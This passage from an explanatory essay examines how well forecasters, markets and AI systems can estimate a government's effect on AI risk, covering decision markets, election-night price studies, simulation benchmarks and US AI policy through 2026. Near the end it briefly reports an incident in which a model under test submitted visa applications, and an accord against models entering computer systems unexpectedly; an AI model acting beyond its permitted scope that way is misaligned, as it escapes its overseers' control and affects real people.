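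*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* describes a more extreme version. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news.) The organiser cancels the market 99.9% of the time and is then free to use the prices in making the decision. The other 0.1% of the time, the organiser decides at random and the bets count. Because traders have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being paid, an organiser who wanted to offer them $10,000 in expected rewards would have to promise $10 million. An insurer might cover that promise for slightly more than $10,000. Commenters doubted that traders would accept such long odds without extra compensation, and one pointed out that the scheme works only for decisions by people who agree to it. For example, someone couldn't use it to learn what would happen if Apple sued them unless Apple agreed to take part.

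The remaining disagreement is about how often the bias matters. Hanson gives an example in which a board should dismiss its chief executive, but the conditional prices favour keeping them. He had to search for a worst case to find this example, and when he tried other relationships between the two share values, the prices rarely favoured the wrong decision. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that bad decisions would be the normal result. The answer depends largely on how much the decision-makers will know that traders don't, which differs between a company board and an electorate.

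### Which remedies an election permits

Elections have a fixed date, so the timing remedy is partly available. In the AI accident example, if forecasters wait until there is only a 2% chance of an accident before the vote, the false gap between the parties shrinks from about two percentage points to about 0.26. But forecasts made the night before are of little use to a donor, or to a party choosing its candidate. The "wait" option isn't available, because voters can't postpone a presidential election until they know more.

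Insider trading helps less here than it would with a company, because tens of millions of voters make the decision. Campaign staff could trade on private polls, but nobody has inside knowledge of what the whole electorate is about to learn. Anders_H's remedy also requires the decision-makers to commit to following the market, which voters won't do.

Forecasters can instead control for a common cause by asking separate questions for when it happens and when it doesn't. In the accident example, they would give 10% for both parties after an accident and 2% for both without one, and the false effect would disappear. Anders_H worried that the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of common causes. Ten yes-or-no causes give 1,024 combinations for each candidate, nearly all of which never happen, and people may disagree about which ten to include.

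A very close election comes near to choosing a president at random. In 2011, Overcoming Bias' *Conditional Close Election Markets* proposed markets whose bets count only if a particular party wins by a tiny margin. When the vote is almost tied, a common cause, such as an accident that frightened voters, is equally likely to have occurred whichever party wins. The difference between the two parties' prices then measures the parties' effects. Hanson counted six presidential elections out of 57 with a margin under 1% of the vote, so a contract on one party would count about 5% of the time. In 2024 Trump's margin was about 1.5 percentage points, so such a market would have refunded everybody. The margin in the deciding state would be a better test than the national margin, because the Electoral College chooses the president.

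Dynomight likes the idea but warns that a close result may itself affect what happens next. If one candidate would dispute a narrow defeat and set off riots that foreign enemies would exploit, the rival would look like the cause of wars in the market's forecasts, even if the rival would be the safer president after any clear victory. A president who barely won might also have less power over Congress, so an estimate of AI risk based on a close election wouldn't necessarily apply to a landslide.

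FutureSearch tries to get a causal estimate by telling its AI forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker in person and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. FutureSearch thinks this works when a specific person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Grants fit those conditions well. An election on the eve of the vote fits the last two, but it has no single decider. The LessWrong volunteers also estimated causal effects directly when they compared Harris with Trump. As with FutureSearch's estimates, no outcome can settle whether theirs were right. Researchers can score this kind of forecast in a simulation, because they can run it twice, but they can't do that with a real country.

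### Reading prices on election night

Economists found another way to use the timing of elections. On election night, each candidate's chance of winning can change by tens of percentage points within hours, while little else in the world changes. If the price of something moves at the same time, then

effect = change in price ÷ change in the probability of winning.

*Partisan Impacts on the Economy* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2007) applied this to the 2004 race between Bush and Kerry. At about 3 p.m. on election day, leaked exit polls wrongly suggested that Kerry was ahead. On a betting site, Bush's chance of winning fell from 55% to 30%, then climbed to 95% that night as officials counted the votes. The polling error changed people's beliefs about the winner without any change in the economy.

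*How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) divides the change in share prices by the change in Bush's chance of winning. In the afternoon his chance fell by about 30 percentage points and futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 0.7%, which gives an effect of 2.3% (0.7% ÷ 0.30). In the evening his chance rose by 65 points and the futures rose by 1.3%, which gives 2.0%. Averaging over half-hour periods, the paper estimates that shares were worth 2.1% more under Bush than under Kerry, with a standard error of 0.5 points.

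The researchers then ran a similar calculation on daily prices from June 2003 to October 2004. Bush's apparent effect on shares was about ten times as large as on election night, presumably because a strong economy helped both Bush and the stock market. His apparent effect on oil had the wrong sign. Traders on election night expected a Bush victory to raise the price by between $0.60 and $1.60 a barrel, but in the daily figures oil tended to be cheaper when Bush's chances were better, because cheap oil helped his campaign. These results are the best evidence that confounding in election forecasts can be large in practice. They may overstate the problem for AI forecasts, though, since voters care much more about the economy than about AI accidents.

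A researcher without the betting data would have had to guess when the news arrived and how likely Bush had seemed to win beforehand. Using nine plausible time windows and assuming an even race, Snowberg and colleagues got estimates from −1.5% to 2.6%. Unrelated news can also distort an estimate that uses a long window. In 2006, shares fell on the night that Republicans lost the House but rose after Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld resigned. If the window had included the resignation, the Democrats' victory in the House would have appeared to raise shares by more than 2%, although traders had hardly reacted to it.

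Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) describes a simpler example from that year. After a political scandal, Graham Platner's chance of dropping out of the Democratic primary in Maine jumped from 9% to 96% in a day, while the Democrats' chance of winning the seat rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing that 9-point rise by 0.87, the increase in the probability that he would drop out, suggests that his candidacy was lowering his party's chance of winning by about 10 points. This assumes that the scandal affected the race only by making him likely to leave. If it also lowered the Democrats' chance by 2 points whoever ran, the correct answer would be nearly 13.

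The election-night method is equivalent to a conditional forecast made at the last possible moment. Suppose forecasters put the risk at *a* if a candidate wins and *b* if the candidate loses, and the chance of winning is *p*. Before the result, their overall forecast should be *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If the candidate wins, it should change to *a*. Dividing that change by 1 − *p* gives *a* − *b*, the gap between the two conditional forecasts just before the result. The method therefore still measures only what people expect a government to do, and they could all be wrong.

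### Whether AI forecasts moved in November 2024

The same calculation would work for AI risk if forecasters had updated an estimate throughout the night. The LessWrong volunteers put the risk at 7.5% under Harris and 8.75% under Trump. Someone who accepted those figures and thought the race was even would have started the evening at about 8.1% and ended it at 8.75%. Websites that round forecasts to the nearest percentage point might barely show this 0.6-point rise.

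There doesn't seem to be a published series of AI risk forecasts from before and after that night. In 2008 the betting site Intrade had contracts on whether oil prices and interest rates would move with the parties' chances on election day. They traded very close to 50%, according to Overcoming Bias' *Intrade's Conditional Prediction Markets*. That might have meant that the parties had no effect or that everyone already expected Barack Obama to win. Nobody seems to have tried similar contracts for AI in 2024.

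Most of the existing forecasts were made at the wrong time. Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden's AI order* (2024) opened on 9 November, four days after the vote, so it has no price from before the result. Its trading totaled $38,220, compared with more than $3.5 million for the contracts on Bush and Kerry on election day and the following morning. Two Metaculus questions about whether Trump would stay in power beyond 2028 closed on 7 November (Metaculus, 2023) because they were conditional on who won. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) gave a 15% chance that developers would still have to report on their models at the end of 2025, but it opened in November 2025, a year after the election result was known.

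Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) was open before and after the election. Forecasters gave an 88.5% chance that a president would revoke or substantially change Biden's AI order before November 2028, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. If forecasters had thought this 95% likely under Trump and 5% likely under Harris in an even race, their estimate should have risen from 50% to 95% on election night. That rise would be easy to see, but it would measure only Trump's expected effect on one order. Forecasters would have to estimate separately how much the order mattered for AI risk, and they disagree about that far more.

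*Mantic Monday*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives one reason why better questions are rare. The questions it raises, such as whether selling American chips to China will help China win the AI race, take years to settle, depend on conditions or have no clear test, and prediction markets can make plenty of money from sport without them. To measure the effect of the November 2028 election, someone would have to open ordinary questions about specific AI harms before the vote and pay forecasters to keep updating their forecasts, to a tenth of a percentage point, until the result was clear.

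## How accurately the effects of governments can be forecast

If someone did open those questions before the 2028 election, the answers would be only as good as people's ability to forecast effects. Forecasting an effect means estimating how much an event's likelihood would change if something else were different, which is a different skill from forecasting whether the event will happen.

A person can be good at one and bad at the other. In the invented example below, a country is deciding whether to create an AI safety agency, and two people forecast whether its AI companies will agree to share their safety research.

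| | Chance without the agency | Chance with the agency | Effect of the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 40% | 60% | up 20 points |
| First forecaster | 10% | 55% | up 45 points |
| Second forecaster | 60% | 80% | up 20 points |

If the country creates the agency, we can check only the middle column of figures against what happens. The first forecaster is off by 5 points in that column and the second by 20, so over many such questions the first would build the better track record, even though the second was exactly right about what the agency would do.

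### The record on events

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting political forecasts from experts and found that the forecasts were often no better than chance. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, experts who drew on many ideas ("foxes") had modest but real insight, while those who explained everything with one big idea ("hedgehogs") were much less accurate than they believed. Formal statistical models beat both groups.

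Later results were more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid five university groups to forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning group and called the top 2% of their volunteers superforecasters. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, these volunteers were 30% better than intelligence analysts who could also see classified information. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead.

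A presidency lasts much longer than 300 days, and its effects on AI risk may last even longer. The best recent test over several years is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The group's median forecasts were much better than a typical individual's, but still no better than assuming the trend would continue.

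Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of that progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters put a 2.3% chance on AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that level in July 2025.

People who were accurate on the 38 questions didn't tend towards any particular view of the long-term risks, so a voter can't use these results to decide whether to trust forecasters who think AI is very dangerous or those who don't. Most of the questions were also about slow trends or unlikely events, which favoured the simple rules.

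For governments, the equivalent of predicting that nothing will change is assuming that the choice of government makes no difference to AI risk. Anyone who offers a more elaborate estimate should be able to show that people who make such estimates are usually more accurate than that assumption.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast events as well as the best human forecasters, or nearly as well. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that in October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of every model on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. By July 2026 several systems were statistically level with them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for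 current information and combines forecasts from several models.

The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the machines are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair.

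Some of the questions also came from prediction markets, and entrants could see the market price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An entrant could therefore do well on these questions mostly by copying the market.

Metaculus, which writes many of its questions by hand, found a larger human lead. Its team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in four quarterly contests from 2024 to 2025, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the professionals were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026. But in that spring's Metaculus Cup, which had about 50 questions, a bot came third behind two humans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concluded in July that the best humans and the best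 bots were too close to tell which were better. Much stronger models have come out since then, so the bots may well be ahead now.

AI forecasters seem to be weaker at judging governments. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues found in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* that AI forecasters' main strategic errors were in judging the incentives of political and business leaders and whether those leaders would follow through. Similarly, many superforecasters surveyed about ForecastBench thought AI did well with plenty of data, as in sport or finance, but struggled with geopolitics, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

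Even people who admire these systems don't always trust their forecasts. For Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked two of them how likely an American–Chinese treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres, was, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports the campaign for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. He could be right, since AI experts have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have, but his support for the treaty could also have made him reluctant to accept the low forecasts.

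### Counterfactual forecasts in simulations

A forecaster who wrongly predicts a disaster can always say that it almost happened or is still to come. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) calls these classic defences. Claims about effects are even easier to defend, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. In a computer simulation, however, researchers can change one thing, rerun the simulation and compare the results.

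IARPA used this idea in its *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* programme. Analysts often draw lessons from what they think would have happened if somebody had acted differently, but IARPA noted that hardly anyone had measured whether such judgements were accurate.

Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* gives the results of the first round. One of the simulations was Civilization V, a strategy game in which empires explore, trade and fight. The researchers let the computer play against itself and gave the forecasters a report of up to 57 pages on one game, in which the Inca became by far the strongest empire. The forecasters then had to estimate how likely the Inca would have been to become the strongest by far if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers knew the answer because they had run the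 game many times with and without the river.

Four teams took part.

| Team | Members | Accuracy compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | 30 superforecasters | 0.6 standard deviations better |
| Raytheon BBN | Screened members of the public, following an eight-step process | 0.37 standard deviations better |
| Charles River Analytics | Not described | About the same |
| Control group | Students of intelligence analysis | – |

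The superforecasters won three of the five rounds of Civilization and every round of the other simulations. One of those simulations was an imaginary epidemic, in which they had to estimate how much closing schools would have slowed the disease. Epidemiologists who had volunteered to advise the team also forecast the epidemic, and Mellers described their forecasts as "way off".

This is the best evidence that people who are good at forecasting events also tend to be better than others at forecasting effects. But the scores are relative, so a team can score well above a group of students and still be badly wrong about how much the river mattered. Quartz doesn't report how far the estimates were from the truth.

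The forecasters could also run 50 games of Civilization themselves before answering, while someone comparing two presidents' effects on AI risk has no completed cases to start from. Ezra Karger, an economist on the superforecasters' team, used those games to work out how often empires reached a given size, and only then read about the Inca. Each game had six empires, which gave him 300 cases.

### A saved game with a new government

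Karger later helped build a similar test for AI forecasters. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) describes a benchmark based on Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. It is closer than FOCUS to the question about governments, because one of the changes is a new form of government.

1. The computer plays a game with several civilisations for 60 turns and saves it.
2. An AI model reads a report on the game and forecasts what will happen later, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240.
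3. The researchers copy the saved game, switch one civilisation's government to a republic and let the computer play on.
4. The model, told about the switch, answers the same questions again.
5. The researchers compare both sets of forecasts with what happened in the altered game.

The gain is how much closer the second forecast was to the outcome than the first. It ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 across the nine models tested. In a second experiment, where the researchers gave a civilisation 500 extra gold instead, the gains ranged from 0.013 to 0.062.

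The models moved their forecasts in a useful direction when they learned about the new government, but the gains were fairly small. On ordinary questions about Freeciv, their average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25. A gain on the second experiment may also require little understanding of cause and effect, because it is easy to work out that a treasury with 500 more gold will probably be larger.

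Lee and colleagues also checked whether the models were merely reacting to the word "if". They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, a placebo condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, almost the same as the 0.169 it got with no condition. With the real switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, which is much worse.

This shows that the model responded to the content of the condition. It is harder to tell whether it responded well, because Lee and colleagues don't specify which game they used to calculate the 0.360. If they used the original game, we would expect a worse score from a model that had correctly adapted its answers to a different world. If they used the altered game, learning about the republic made the forecasts much worse, the opposite of what happened with the other nine models.

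The experiments are also limited because the researchers played each altered game only once. If a model gives an event a 30% chance and the event happens, the model may have set the chance too low, or the game may have taken an unlikely turn. The researchers call the experiments demonstrations and point out that Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules and don't adapt as human opponents would.

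In November, a second version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models. It removed much of the luck by replaying each saved world 1,000 times, so that a forecast could be compared with the true probability. In one test, the models forecast an event in Freeciv, were given one true fact about what had happened after turn 60, and forecast again.

When the new fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average their revised forecasts were no more accurate than their original ones.

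The models' starting forecasts caused more error than their updates did. After learning the fact, the models had an average squared error of 0.119, or about 34 percentage points. Someone who knew the true probability beforehand and ignored the fact would have had an error of 0.015, or about 12 percentage points.

The models usually got the direction right, which is mildly good news for people who care mainly about whether a government raises or lowers AI risk. It should not reassure them much, because the test was about conditional probabilities. The fact in the test happened to be true and was not a change the researchers had made. The LessWrong volunteers also estimated a difference of only 1.25 points between Harris and Trump, far below the five-point threshold.

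The November study tested causal forecasts with an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people. Given a description of the first 20 days, the models forecast how many more people would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers did better than a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. They were least accurate at 25% coverage and most accurate at 90%, perhaps because a measure that nearly ends an epidemic has a more predictable result than one that only slows it.

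When nobody received the vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a forecast that used just the numbers in the report and the standard equations for the spread of a disease. Forecasters who have good equations for how something works should probably use them. No such equations exist for the effect of a government on AI risk, and the models that come closest, those of AI races, use invented or illustrative numbers.

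Both studies grade only the forecast for the altered world so, as in the safety agency example, a forecaster could score well and still be wrong about the size of the effect.

### Rare events and unstable worlds

AI catastrophes are expected to be rare, and the November study suggests that AI models overestimate the probability of rare events when they make forecasts. In Micropolis, a city-building game with fires and other disasters, the researchers selected 940 events with a true probability of 5% or less. The average true probability was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Every model would have done better by answering 5% each time.

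Part of this overestimation comes from how the researchers chose the questions. If they pick only unlikely events, almost any mistake will be an overestimate. But an error of several points is larger than most of the effects people have claimed for a president. The error would cancel out if it were the same under both governments, but neither study shows whether it is.

Forecasting mistakes in simulated worlds can carry over to the real one. In Freeciv, the models set the upper end of their long-range forecasts too low. Lee and colleagues found the same error when they asked models to forecast real measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962. The number of cases 20 weeks ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time, when it should have done so at most a quarter of the time.

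Some systems may be too unstable for anyone to work out what would have happened otherwise. In *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2026) studied simple systems in which tiny differences grow quickly, as they do in the weather. Even when they knew the equations, a slight error in one number could make their estimate of the alternative path badly wrong. They could still follow the real path accurately because new observations kept correcting their estimate, but nobody can observe the alternative path.

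It isn't clear that politics behaves like this. A net effect is also a difference between two probabilities, so a forecaster doesn't have to predict a particular course of events. Similarly, someone can estimate the chance of rain in Paris on an April day ten years from now by looking up how often it rains there in April, without knowing whether it will rain that day. The finding casts more doubt on detailed stories about what a Harris administration would have done in June 2026 than on estimates of a net effect.

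### Predicting the results of trials

Researchers can also test forecasts of real-world effects by running an experiment and asking people to predict the results. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts how 15 incentives would affect people paid to press keys on a keyboard. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Highly cited professors were no more accurate than other experts.

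Forecasters did worse in a larger trial. In *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021) tested 54 programmes to encourage about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Experts in public health, practitioners of behavioural science and members of the public all failed to predict which programmes would work best.

The two tasks differed in a way that matters for forecasting governments. DellaVigna and Pope told their experts how three of the incentives had worked before asking about the other 15, some of which were very different from each other. The gym programmes were all plausible attempts to do the same thing. Forecasters comparing two presidents have no earlier results to start from, and presidents differ in dozens of ways at once. Averaging many people's forecasts will probably help, as it did with the keyboard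 task, but only if their errors aren't all in the same direction.

### What hindsight can recover

Researchers who can't run an experiment can still estimate in hindsight how leaders affected things that countries measure regularly. Most of this work is about economic growth.

The simplest way to estimate a government's effect is to compare average outcomes under different governments. In *Presidents and the US Economy*, Blinder and Watson (2016) found that the American economy grew by 4.33% a year under Democratic presidents and 2.54% under Republicans between 1949 and 2012. The gap of 1.79 percentage points is large, but they found little sign that government spending, taxes or interest rates explained it. Much of it came from oil prices, productivity and conditions abroad, which presidents hardly control, so crediting presidents with the whole gap would overstate their effect. Forecasters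 could easily make the same mistake about AI, because a president may happen to be in office when a dangerous new ability appears.

A better method is to build a comparison country. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch studied 51 populist presidents and prime ministers who governed between 1900 and 2020. They compared each country with a weighted average of other countries, chosen to closely match its economy before the populist took office. They took any later gap between the two as an estimate of the leader's effect. After 15 years, income per person was about 10% lower than in the comparison country. The estimate assumes that the two economies would have stayed similar without the populist, which is less certain if populists tend to win when a country is heading for trouble.

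Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, found something closer to a natural experiment. They identified 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The state of the economy is unlikely to explain the timing of these deaths, so if growth changes unusually sharply when such leaders die, the leaders themselves must have mattered.

Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed after national leaders died in office. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect was strong in autocracies, where leaders face few constraints, but they could not detect it in democracies. American presidents face few checks on AI policy, so they might matter more for AI than the results for democracies suggest. The method tests for large changes in either direction, so it can show that leaders matter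 without showing whether a particular leader was good or bad.

### Why these methods fail for a rare catastrophe

An economy produces a new growth figure every few months. A catastrophe usually produces no figure at all. Suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe in a four-year term is 8% under one kind of government and 7% under another, and researchers could observe as many independent terms as they liked. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of terms they would need under each government is roughly

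n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.01² ≈ 10,900.

That is more than 43,000 years of each.

An artificial twin wouldn't help even if the effect were larger, because too few other countries have leading AI companies. China has some, but its AI policy responds to America's, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the American government's actions. A catastrophe could also cross borders. If an AI system killed a tenth of the people in every country, the United States would look no worse than its twin, so the method would estimate an effect of zero even if the American government had caused the disaster.

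Sudden deaths in office are no more useful. No American president has died of natural causes in office since Franklin Roosevelt in 1945, and if one did, the vice president would probably keep many of the same officials and policies.

Researchers could measure a government's effect on things that happen more often than catastrophes, such as smaller accidents, thefts of AI models or failures in safety tests. The methods used to study economic growth might work for some of these, particularly if American states or a larger number of countries adopt different rules at different times. To estimate the effect on the risk of catastrophe, researchers would still have to estimate how much a drop in small accidents lowers the chance of a very large one, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn that from.

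## How the 2024 forecasts compare with events up to December 2026

Many people who commented in 2024 on Trump's effect on AI risk also predicted what the next government would do. Two years of orders, rules and deals are enough to check most of those predictions, but nobody can yet check the claims about risk.

### The record since January 2025

| Date | What the administration did |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Revoked Biden's order on AI safety |
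| May 2025 | Announced the end of a Biden rule on exports of AI chips |
| July 2025 | Published an action plan for AI |
| 11 December 2025 | Ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws |
| January 2026 | Issued a rule that could allow sales of up to a million AI chips to China |
| May 2026 | Delayed an order on reviewing new AI models |
| Early June 2026 | Issued a slimmer version of that order |
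| 12 June 2026 | Barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models |
| 26 June 2026 | Let selected organisations use one of the two again |
| 30 June 2026 | Lifted the remaining restrictions |
| 29 September 2026 | Signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies |
| October 2026 | Started a task force on AI and told companies to report incidents |
| November 2026 | Blocked China's remote access to the latest chips |
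| 3 December 2026 | Announced dates by which the six companies would hire auditors |

In 2025 the Trump administration mostly removed rules. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of returning to the White House and that same week gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. In May the Commerce Department said it would rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule on chip exports. Just Security quotes the department as saying the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies.

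The Nation (2025) complained that the action plan did nothing meaningful about the risk of advanced AI failing disastrously. That is a little harsh, because the plan recommended government tests of advanced models for national security risks, and research into making AI easier to understand and control. But it didn't require companies to do anything about those risks.

The December 2025 order created a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. State of AI noted that a federal law expressly overriding those laws would settle the dispute more durably, but only Congress can pass one.

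The administration changed direction in the spring of 2026. A journalist at The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, gave three reasons: Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at hacking that it alarmed national security officials, other countries had begun to write their own rules, and David Sacks, who favoured light regulation, had lost his post as White House AI adviser in March.

The June order invites companies to show the government a new model up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, and it rules out mandatory licensing, according to FAS. Days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two models. Lawfare describes this as the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The ban was partly eased on 26 June and fully reversed the following Tuesday, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn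 on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic restored general access on 1 July.

In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. Trump replied that AI would do "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*). Two weeks later Trump signed the accord, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord includes independent audits and protections against models getting into computer systems unexpectedly (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

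A State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said the task force's first action followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. The task force has 120 days to do its work, so its recommendations should arrive in early 2027.

The newest commitments date from 3 December. By the end of the month, each of the six companies is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

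### How the predictions did

| Prediction from around the 2024 election | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trump will repeal Biden's AI order | Right | He did it on his first day |
| Washington will mostly let AI companies regulate themselves | Mixed | There is still no federal safety law, but the government forced two models offline |
| States will regulate AI more | Right | They did, and Trump tried to stop them |
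| The government will take a hard line on China | Mixed | It loosened some chip controls and tightened others |
| The United States will cooperate less with other countries | Right so far | It opposed common rules at the United Nations |
| A unified government will act fast | Mixed | Trump did, but Congress didn't |
| Elon Musk will push Trump towards AI safety | Wrong | Policy in 2025 went the other way |
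| Policy will become harder to predict | Mixed | The methods changed abruptly, but the aims hardly changed |
| AI risk will be higher than under Harris | Not yet decidable | Nobody can observe a Harris presidency |

The repeal of Biden's AI order was the easiest event to forecast, but forecasters disagreed about its timing. In October 2024 the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, asked its panel whether the next president would revoke the order within 100 days. In *A Close Presidential Race*, the panel gave a 35% chance if Trump won and 1.2% if Harris did. Several forecasters expected a repeal eventually but doubted that Trump would do it so soon. One thought AI companies' chief executives wanted to keep the order and had influence with him.

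The 35% forecast has a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 for a guess of 50%. The Metaculus forecast of 88.5% did much better, scoring about 0.01, but its question was easier, with a deadline of November 2028. Metaculus forecasters could also keep updating for eleven weeks after the election.

In this case, forecasters would have done best by believing Trump's December 2023 promise to cancel the order "on day one". Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?* lists more than a dozen people and organisations that expected a repeal, including Hammond, who predicted on 8 November that it would probably come on the first day. The list isn't a fair test of forecasters in general, since several entries are dated after the repeal.

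The prediction of light regulation looked right for more than a year. Two days after the election, the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for mandatory safety rules, expected companies' voluntary commitments to become the main form of oversight. In late 2025, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* put the chance of a federal law regulating AI by the end of the year at 1%, and Congress didn't pass one.

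The accord of September 2026 also fits that prediction closely. The June ban doesn't, because a company isn't regulating itself when the government orders it to withdraw its best models. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 21% chance of such a law or order during the year. Trump had already signed the June order, so they evidently thought a voluntary review wouldn't count. An export-control letter isn't a statute or an executive order either, so such questions could all resolve "no" while the government exercised real power over new models.

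How a forecasting question resolves can depend heavily on its wording, as with one about the US AI Safety Institute. The Center for AI Policy had warned that repealing Biden's order could disrupt or end the institute's testing of models before release. The government restructured the institute and dropped "safety" from its name. A moderator therefore resolved Manifold's *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety* as "no", although one trader argued that the new body wasn't really about safety. The new body has since agreed to test several companies' models before release, so "no" looks like the better answer.

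Center for AI Policy's *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) correctly predicted that states would step in and create a patchwork of AI rules. California, for example, passed a transparency law for developers of the most advanced AI. The essay did not predict that the president would direct lawyers to challenge these rules.

It also correctly expected competition with China to dominate discussions of AI policy. In May 2026, Trump gave America's lead over China as his reason for delaying the order on new models. But this competition did not lead to steadily tighter controls on chips, which were loosened in January 2026 before being tightened in November.

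The LessWrong volunteers gave Harris only a slight edge in international negotiation. The Swift Centre's panel put the chance of leaving a defence treaty at 14% under Trump and 2.5% under Harris. In September 2026, Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this set the United States apart even from China's leader, Xi Jinping.

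The June ban also caused trouble with friendly countries because it shut out their cyber defenders. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). But Axios also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held talks during the G7 summit in June about giving more countries access to advanced models.

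One Swift Centre forecaster expected Trump to replace civil servants with loyalists, which would make dramatic policy changes easier. That forecast fits the repeal and the June ban, which took only a letter. But unified government didn't help much, since Republicans controlled both houses of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026 without passing a law on the safety of advanced AI.

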